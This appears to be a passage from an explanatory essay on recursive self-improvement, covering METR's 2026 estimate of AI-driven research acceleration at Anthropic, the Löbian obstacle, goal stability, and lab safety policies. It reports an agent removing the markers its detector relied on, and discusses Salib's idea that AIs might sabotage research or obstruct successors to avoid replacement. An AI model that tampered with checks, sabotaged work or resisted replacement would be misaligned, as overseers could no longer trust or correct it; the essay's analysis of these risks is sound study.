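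A low value of *g* today does not show that *g* will stay low. If self-improvement has the threshold of capability that Hall considered, *g* rises with ability, and every program below the threshold would fail in much the way the sceptics described. Fifty years of failure are therefore as consistent with such a threshold as with the sceptics' conclusion.

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had a different reason for doubt. He thinks progress comes mostly from many small improvements made by many people in many places, and only a little from great insights. On this view, a machine that got better at design would improve one contribution among thousands. To outpace the rest of the world, it would have to reproduce most of what everyone else contributes.

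This is a good argument against a single machine rapidly improving itself in a basement. It is a weaker argument against rapid progress at a large company, which can put copies of an AI to work on thousands of small improvements at once. Progress could then be very fast even if it is as piecemeal as Hanson expects. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

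Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to run away. If that means a *g* between 0.1 and 0.2, feedback would add 11% to 25% to the progress people would make without it. Two months later, METR published an estimate that looks considerably higher.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside look so far at whether an AI company's own models are speeding up its research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which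 it used mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the pace seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

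The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier numbers were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

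The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. A system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he thinks these models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. Someone looking only at public models could still see that pattern.

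They don't establish a runaway either. Two laboratories could have identical records today, each having gone from one unit of progress a year to two, and still diverge. One could continue at two units a year for good. The other could double its pace after every two units, so that its next two take six months, the two after that take three, and its progress becomes infinite a year from now. METR's finding that the line became steeper and the 1.9 are both compatible with either future.

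A longer series would help, but it would come late. Benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them, so by the time a steeper trend is clear, the company may have trained another model or two. Anthropic told prospective investors on 2 November that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterward, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

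### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Research can speed up without any feedback, so the cause of an acceleration matters as much as its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

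Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. This seems to dismiss research breakthroughs too quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration. The faster improvement began at about the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and greater spending on computation while models answer questions. So a new training method can apparently make the whole trend steeper without AI doing the research. METR may well have had evidence against such an explanation at Anthropic,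 but the public cannot check whether it did.

If METR's guess is right, it gives a crude estimate of the feedback. With the old pace set at 1 and the present pace at 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of the total. If AI kept supplying exactly 40% of the pace, the loop would behave like one with a *g* of 0.4. It would multiply what people achieve without it by about 1.7, and the pace would stay constant. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, give *g* values of 0.18 and 0.53. The lower value is close to Naam's figure as read above, and none of these values is near 1.

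This calculation can't rule out a runaway, however, because AI's share of the pace can't exceed 100% even in a runaway. The share would keep rising in a runaway, so its trend is more useful to know, and METR's findings on the trend give sceptics less support. METR thought AI's contribution had grown over time, and it found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about the bottlenecks, because its understanding of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

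Its headline figure could also be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress may be slower on other tasks. The period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the contrast. But METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and thought the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

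Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they make the work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

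### Anthropic's own figures

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it in July.

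In September, Anthropic still said it had found no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 were made at different times from different sets of models, so together they don't establish an acceleration. METR's result and Anthropic's differ less than they seem to, because METR's range includes everything from 1.5 to 2, and a threshold at exactly 2 turns a small disagreement about measurement into a yes or a no.

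On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. According to Zinner, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automation must plausibly cause a substantial part of this, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up even more.

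A constant doubling would not meet that last requirement, so the announcement is about feedback as well as speed. The announcement rests on forecasts that outsiders mostly can't examine. The filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and the redactions kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts for future models.

### Tasks, code and opinion

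Anthropic grades its AI research and development by how much of the work AI does, from AL0 (none) to AL5 (all of it, fully autonomously). Claude "leads" 26% of the work, which is the share graded AL4. According to Business Today, that share was below 1% in February 2026, and by August AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that it does not lead. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. At 90% the pace would be ten times the original, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come as AI took over the last few tasks, so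 a weak feedback loop today is a poor guide to how strong the loop would be then.

Anthropic's figures for computer code are more dramatic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still argues that the increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

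A common formula in economics, though not the model Kwa uses, illustrates how an eightfold increase in coding output could only double the value of research. If coding accounts for a third of that value, multiplying coding output by eight multiplies the total by the cube root of eight, which is 2. If coding accounts for only a fifth, the total is multiplied by about 1.5. The effect would be even smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job, which is quite possible.

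Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

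Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how strong the claim of a fourfold productivity increase is when taken literally. The company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed, with no exhaustion or loss of quality. The extra time would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the post, a gain this large is very unlikely. If staff who report a twelvefold gain are thinking mostly of the tasks where AI helps most, their answers are consistent with the company only doubling its pace.

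All this evidence mixes people's work with AI's. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested what agents could do with much less human help. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

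Two papers are far too few to establish a failure rate, and both companies have released stronger models since. The test does not conflict with METR's estimate. METR's interviewees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that these would soon play a larger role. An agent that does all the engineering for a study can save researchers months, even if they have to reject its conclusions. But in a loop without people, the agents would have to decide which results to build on, and the agents in this test had twice produced results that the authors thought should be thrown away.

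## Whether a machine can check a change before making it

A system that improves itself without people must decide which changes to keep. Finding a sound design first is worth the wait only if later versions also decide well. An obvious safeguard is to accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Such proofs are so hard to find that nobody has built a Gödel machine, which would require them. A second difficulty would remain even for a machine with perfect axioms and unlimited time.

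### Trusting a successor's proofs

Suppose a delivery planner reasons entirely in a formal logic, T. It installs a successor only if it can prove in T that the successor will never leave out an address. One candidate uses the same logic and follows the same rule, but finds proofs faster.

The planner can't work out in advance everything its successor will do. If it could, it would have little to gain from installing the successor. One system must therefore be able to trust another without predicting its decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses Yudkowsky's name for this requirement, the Vingean principle.

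So the planner needs a general argument that the successor's actions are safe, based on two premises: the successor acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) that a planner reasoning in T cannot establish that whatever T proves is true.

The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let X be any statement, and suppose T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true". Löb showed that T can then prove X. His proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then X is true."

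1. Suppose T proves S. T can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. X follows from these two facts, so T proves X. T can carry out this reasoning itself, and so it can show that if T proves S, then T proves X.
2. By assumption, T can show that if it proves X, then X is true. Together with step 1, this gives "if T proves S, then X is true".
3. But that is S. So T has just proved S.
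4. T can verify that it has proved S, and by step 2 it concludes that X is true.

The argument works for any statement X, including "no round leaves out an address" and "2 + 2 = 5". If T could prove that all its own proofs are sound, it could therefore prove every statement, which would make it useless for checking changes.

A consistent logic can prove "if this logic proves the statement, the statement is true" only for statements that it can already prove. That isn't enough for the planner, which has to trust proofs that its successor hasn't found yet. Because its rule forbids any change that it can't prove safe, the planner must reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it has found no fault in it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust such a successor the Löbian obstacle. A design "tiles" if each system can approve the next one built to the same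 design.

The obstacle doesn't rule out every change. The planner could still install a faster sorting routine after proving that it gives the same results as the old one. But the planner has trouble checking a successor that will make new decisions, and recursive self-improvement needs successors of that kind.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

A stronger logic can prove that a weaker one is reliable. The planner could start with a logic at level 10 and approve a successor that reasons at level 9, which could approve one at level 8, and so on until the series ends after ten successors. Builders could start at level one billion instead, but each system could still approve fewer generations than the one before it. Advocates of the design-first approach hope instead that later systems will be better judges of change.

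Another way is to keep a permanent proof checker and require every successor to submit its proofs to that checker. People then vouch for the checker, so no system has to prove its own logic sound. This resembles GOLEM's fixed parts and the piece of Eurisko that Lenat prevented the program from changing. It has the same drawback, because the system can never replace the checker with a better one.

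A third approach replaces certainty with probability. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues set out to show this. They ask whether an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value would ever prefer to rewrite itself.

An agent that seems rational may still have reason to rewrite itself. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he pays it $100, but only if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it learns of the bet before the toss, it does better by rewriting itself into an agent that pays.

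Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin fell. Such an agent pays without having to rewrite itself. There is a short proof that it doesn't need to modify itself if it chooses its whole plan of action at once and only its outward behaviour affects the outcome. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the plan with self-modification is never better. For example, a robot could pretend to alter its circuits with a soldering iron and then act as if it had.

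They acknowledge that this proof is too easy. It assumes an agent that plans its response to every situation in one enormous calculation. No powerful system could do this, and an agent that did would not be trusting a later self. Their more realistic theorem covers an agent that decides case by case, without knowing its later decisions, and it needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes exactly one response and can't set off further modifications, which excludes most of what people mean by recursive self-improvement. Another is that the agent knows how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move.

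A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-like assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choice is slightly wrong, the theorem's conclusion is off by at most the same amount. For example, an error of 0.01 could make a self-modification look up to 0.01 better than it should. Small errors could still matter to an agent that faces thousands of such choices, and the note's approach requires the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

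Demski and colleagues observe that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences. Their results show only that the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so when it is indifferent.

None of this is close to a check that an engineer could run on a neural network. Demski has since moved towards a question nearer to current practice, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS. He models human scientific progress and AI progress as two reasoners with limited time to think, and asks when the human one should trust the AI one.

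### Which goal does the judging

A system that can predict the effects of a change still needs a standard for judging them. The standard matters most when the system is changing its own goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It earns a reward for legal moves and for winning. The agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to reset its goal to a function that always returns 1. Its only remaining task is to prevent anyone from changing the goal back.

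Whether an agent would use the command depends on how it values the future. In the standard formula, the value of a course of action is the expected sum

*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

where each *u* is the score for one period, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. If the agent can change its goal, its designer has to settle two things that the formula leaves open: whether the old goal or the new one supplies the future scores, and whether the agent takes account of how the new goal will change its behaviour.

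As an example with invented figures, suppose a planner's current goal is to deliver parcels on time, and it delivers 90% of them on time. It considers two changes. The first is a goal that gives it the maximum score whatever happens, after which it would stop planning and no parcels would arrive. The second is a goal that people want it to adopt, the average of the share of parcels delivered on time and the share of drivers who finish within their hours. With that goal, 85% of parcels would arrive on time and 97% of drivers would finish within their hours, for an average of 91%.

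| How the planner values the future | Keep present goal | Always full marks | Add drivers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| By its present goal, assuming its behaviour stays the same | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| By its present goal, given how it will really behave | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 |

The planner in the first row wrecks itself on purpose. The second is indifferent, so it might wreck itself by accident. Only the third has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent values the future in the third way.

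Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger than an earlier one by Bill Hibbard, who had shown that at least one of the best available strategies involves no self-modification. They show that essentially none of the best strategies involve it, so the agent can't pick a bad one from several that look equally good. Their model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which real systems can't always do, so its restraint doesn't depend on a lack of opportunity. The designers also don't need to penalise every self-modification, which would discourage useful changes such as making code do the same job faster.

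In the third row, the planner also refuses the change involving drivers' hours, as expected from the premise about protected goals. A builder who wants a goal to be stable but still correctable by the builder needs more than this way of valuing the future.

The theorem also assumes that the agent plans perfectly by its own beliefs, which an early system doesn't do. If its planner wrongly predicts that a new goal will raise deliveries to 92%, when the goal will actually cut them to 60%, the system will accept the change even though it judges by the right standard. So the result supports finding a sound design first, but that design has to include the right way of valuing the future, the right goal, and enough foresight to apply them.

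The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that a machine with foresight would keep a fixed goal. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014), he imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of human souls that reach heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance. Once it fully understands human consciousness, it finds that there are no souls, which leaves its goal undefined. Tegmark thinks that goals such as making human life meaningful could become undefined in the same way.

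Everitt's theorem doesn't resolve this, because in that model a goal is a function that scores every possible history of actions and observations. Such a goal can't become undefined, but nobody knows how to write "a meaningful life" in that form. Tegmark's other example is less convincing. He compares the AI to people who use contraception and so defeat the "goal" for which evolution shaped them. But those people are still pursuing the desires evolution gave them, which were never quite a desire for descendants, so the example illustrates a failure to install the intended goal rather than the loss of one.

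### Drift in systems that learn by trial

Today's self-modifying systems make a change, test it, and keep it if it scores well, without proving anything about it. This works tolerably well for a program with one job. Yampolskiy points out that a general-purpose system may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement.

An agent that improves at the tested task may still produce weak descendants, so Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, rated coding agents by how well their descendants performed. A score is also unreliable if the agent can tamper with it, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers its detector relied on.

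A useless change can also pass its tests by luck, and the more changes a system tries, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose a useless change has an even chance of passing each test. It passes ten in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, but if the system tries 1,000 useless changes, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes all ten. With 20 tests, that chance falls to about 0.1%. A system that can try many more changes therefore needs more tests, and it needs new ones because it may have fitted itself to the old ones.

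*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) develops a more general version of this problem. A change may improve a system's performance now but damage its ability to learn reliably from limited data, by making it flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones. The paper proves that the usual guarantees about learning hold under self-modification only if there is a limit on how flexible the system can become. It proposes accepting a change only if the changed system performs better on data held back for testing and stays under such a limit. This checks whether the system still learns well, so a system that was learning a bad goal efficiently would pass.

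*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines how safety drifts as agents built on language models change in four ways: further training of the model, memory, tools that they write or reuse, and changes to the order in which they work. It found safety problems in all four, even in agents based on leading models of the time. Some agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they accumulated memories of past tasks. Others introduced security holes by reusing tools without examining them closely.

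The drift through memory is probably the most worrying for anyone who hopes to approve changes one at a time. A customer-service agent might record that customers who got refunds gave high ratings. Each entry is true and harmless on its own, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject it, but after a few hundred of them the agent may start giving refunds that nobody asked for. The review therefore has to cover what the agent now does as well as what it has just added to its memory.

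These results come from systems whose builders didn't try especially hard to prevent drift, and they give little evidence of how fast drift would compound over many generations. An evaluator that gets harder as the agents improve, like the Red Queen Gödel Machine's, keeps the tests useful, but it would still miss any fault it doesn't test for.

### A machine that fears its successor

If people can't tell whether a more capable system will share their goals, the system may have the same trouble with its own successor, and that might restrain it. The economist Joshua Gans was the first to formalize this argument.

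*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from a standard thought experiment in which a very capable AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes over all the world's resources to do so. Gans models an economy in which a more powerful agent can seize everything a weaker one has. The paperclip AI begins with no power, so it has to become more powerful before it can seize anything.

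Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take all the resources for its own purpose, so the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on. It does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they can't seize its resources. The paperclip AI remains powerless, gets its steel by trade, and on Gans's account leaves people no worse off.

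The conclusion depends on the power-seeking AI returning nothing. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 150 million paperclips with the help of a research AI, while a power-seeking AI could seize enough steel for 10 billion. If there were a 2% chance that the power-seeking AI would hand over its steel, switching it on would yield 200 million paperclips on average, and an AI that cared only about that average would choose it over the research AI. If the possible gain were larger, an even smaller chance of getting the steel would be enough.

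Gans himself raises the related objection that an AI might be able to write a better contract with its offspring than people can write with an AI. He replies that the offspring could never be quite sure that it had gathered enough power, or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep gathering more. But he concedes that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine already violates his first assumption, that improvement requires a separate agent, in a small way, because its agents improve by rewriting their own tools.

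The law professor Peter Salib makes the argument without those assumptions. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he considers a paperclip-making AI that designs a more capable version of itself. Giving the new version the same goal doesn't make it safe for the original. If the goal credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the new version is a stronger rival.

The AI could avoid this by giving both versions a single shared score, but training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues the score it was trained on. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a setting where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value keys. Similarly, the first paperclip AI might have learned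 to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same score, finds that casting is quicker and learns to value casting. The first AI would then see its successor as wasting metal. It can't copy its preference for bending into the successor, because that preference is spread over billions of parameters that it can't read any better than people can.

Salib then asks when an AI would notice the danger, and considers the order in which it might acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. He expects recognition first, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, then self-improvement, which few people can do, and alignment last, since nobody has managed it. An AI that acquired the abilities in this order would stop at roughly human level until it had worked out how to align its successor,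 which would give people time to solve the problem too.

The more alarming cases are those where an AI learns to align its successors before it can build them, because it could then improve itself without risking misaligned successors. Salib answers that this would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI, in which case people would probably soon solve alignment themselves. But this treats alignment as equally hard for people and for an AI, and an AI that could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself might find it easier.

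### Where the restraint might fail

Some improvements don't change a system's goals. If a system finds a way to run the same model twice as fast on the same chips, it gets twice as much work done, with much less risk to its goals than retraining would pose. Salib regards faster hardware as a limited and fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement. It might require a chip factory, which people would notice, and a mind that runs much faster could develop different priorities. But efficient software needs no factory, and it drives the software loop in which each gain makes more research possible. A cautious AI could improve itself this way for a while before it had to retrain anything, though probably not indefinitely.

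Competition could also change an AI's calculation. The argument assumes that an AI which declines to improve itself can carry on as it is. But an AI might expect its owners to replace it within a year, and think their next model has a 5% chance of sharing its goals. If designing the replacement itself would raise that chance to 30%, it should do so, even though the replacement would probably still not share its goals. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and takes this as a reason for AIs to obstruct the development of new ones, but it is at least as good a reason for them to take part in that development.

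Salib also thinks AIs could hold back together more easily than people can, partly because there would be few of them at first. They might also show one another their code to prove their intentions, or recognise that an exact copy will decide as they do. Sharing code requires each AI to understand another's code, which he admits may be a hard problem in itself. Relying on copies works better, since companies run many copies of the same model, but it doesn't cover other companies' models or the next one that people build.

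Other systems may not assess the danger. Eurisko rewrote its own rules without any model of how this might go wrong, and the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were following an instruction to improve. Salib accepts that people could improve AI using narrow systems that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls this a serious danger but sets it aside because his argument concerns systems that act for their own reasons. This excludes much current AI research, in which people tell a model to work on the next one. A language model can also explain the risk well when asked, without this affecting what it does when fixing a training script.

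A system that saw the danger and acted on it might not be reassuring either. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to further progress might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, and produce false results that lead to dead ends. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from building something worse. But anyone using such a system to search for a sound design would be relying on one with a motive to make the search fail, and its sabotage could look much like ordinary bad luck.

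## Applying stages to AI laboratories, and whether the stages hold

Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber and Salib all imagined a machine that decides whether to change itself. At AI companies, people and models instead share the research that produces a new model, and the old model stays unchanged. A rule against self-modification would not stop this, so many later writers apply stages to the research. They set conditions on when a company may start or continue a training run, who may use the resulting model, and how much of the research people keep for themselves.

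### Improvement without a self-improving machine

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that progress in AI comes from many loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time, while people move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, it is improving AI at a pace with no obvious limit, yet no part of the process has to rewrite itself.

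Drexler also thought developers would have little reason to build a self-transforming agent. A machine that could rewrite itself into something far more capable would first have to be good at AI development. Its developers would already have had weaker versions and would know how to use them for particular research tasks. By the time they could build the self-transforming machine, they would have an automated research process that could produce whatever system they wanted. Putting that process inside one opaque agent would be harder, and Drexler saw no benefit in it.

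If he is right, several of the older worries become weaker. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software, so development can avoid the period Yudkowsky feared, in which a system rewrites itself without a way to keep its goals. People can test a new version before they use it, and keep the old one. If somebody else approves the successor, a model also doesn't have to prove its own logic sound.

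Even if no system modifies itself, gains can compound, and a fault can pass from one generation to the next through the tools that one model builds for another. Suppose a company has a model write the safety tests for its successor. The model doesn't recognise a certain kind of deception, so its tests don't check for it. The successor passes, then writes the tests for the model after it. The fault has spread much as it would in a seed AI.

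Drexler also warned that automated research could help people build the risky agents it makes unnecessary, and that it would give bad actors better tools. He added that well-behaved components might behave badly in combination. He expected developers to notice and avoid such combinations, which he thought easier than confining a self-modifying adversary.

Some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 began in training and testing, which undermines one of Drexler's assumptions. He thought basic research needed little human intervention because its results need not affect the world directly, and that people could concentrate their guidance on applications. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. Companies also now use general-purpose agents for many of the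 tasks that Drexler thought specialised tools could do. If one model writes the code, runs the tests and monitors for problems, these tasks are no longer so loosely connected, and a single fault can appear in all of them.

### Keeping people in the research

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, of Meta's research group FAIR, object to the aim of removing human researchers as quickly as possible. They would instead build AI to do research with people. Developers would write benchmarks for collaboration, covering tasks from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and train models to do well on them, as they already do for programming.

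They claim this would be faster as well as safer. People and AI are good at different things, and the biggest advances so far took human researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends, both of which a good collaborator could reduce. It would be safer because people could steer at every step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need.

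This position paper contains no experiment comparing the two approaches. Its claim about speed rests partly on AI not yet being mature enough to improve itself. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, so the speed advantage of keeping people involved should shrink. While AI needs human help, their involvement doesn't slow a company down. Once AI no longer needs that help, people slow the work down, and the company has to choose between speed and safety. Weston and Foerster also accept that the end result would be a system able to improve itself, but they set no condition for letting it do so.

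OpenAI's research already looks something like co-improvement. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. People still set the research priorities and judge the results.

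It is hard to tell from such figures how much that judgment is worth. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that human approval would mean much if the AI were far more capable than the people approving its plans. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he gives the example of a judge who must decide on bail after a program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to fairly simple software on a familiar question, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system that vouches for a more capable one.

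### Thresholds and safety cases

Companies set out many of their conditions in frontier safety policies, an idea METR introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most advanced systems acceptable. A typical policy names a dangerous capability and describes what the company will do when a model has it.

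By November 2026, Anthropic had met its automated research threshold of roughly doubling the pace of progress, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI had released that model, so reaching the High level does not require work to stop until somebody finds a better design.

It matters a great deal whether such rules apply to models that a company uses only internally, because a model can speed up the design of its successor for months without any customer using it. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI says its risk assessments cover externally deployed models, but cover internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires,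 but the company can change it at any time.

By November, OpenAI was describing three stages for each model in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): research in isolated environments, internal use by employees, and release to the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the first stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet trust that the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. It gives the models no live internet access during frontier training, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is staged access rather than staged self-improvement, because a model that never leaves the first stage could still produce ideas for the next model.

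OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, comes closer to staging improvement itself. It borrows the safety case from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, proposing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

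卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work. The training team presents its evidence on the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of the run. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run alone. If staff later find a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, they must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

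The dissenting report is a sensible guard against approval becoming routine, as it might with Yudkowsky's switch, because it gives one person the job of finding fault. The rule for alerts has also become stricter. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges such an alert in time.

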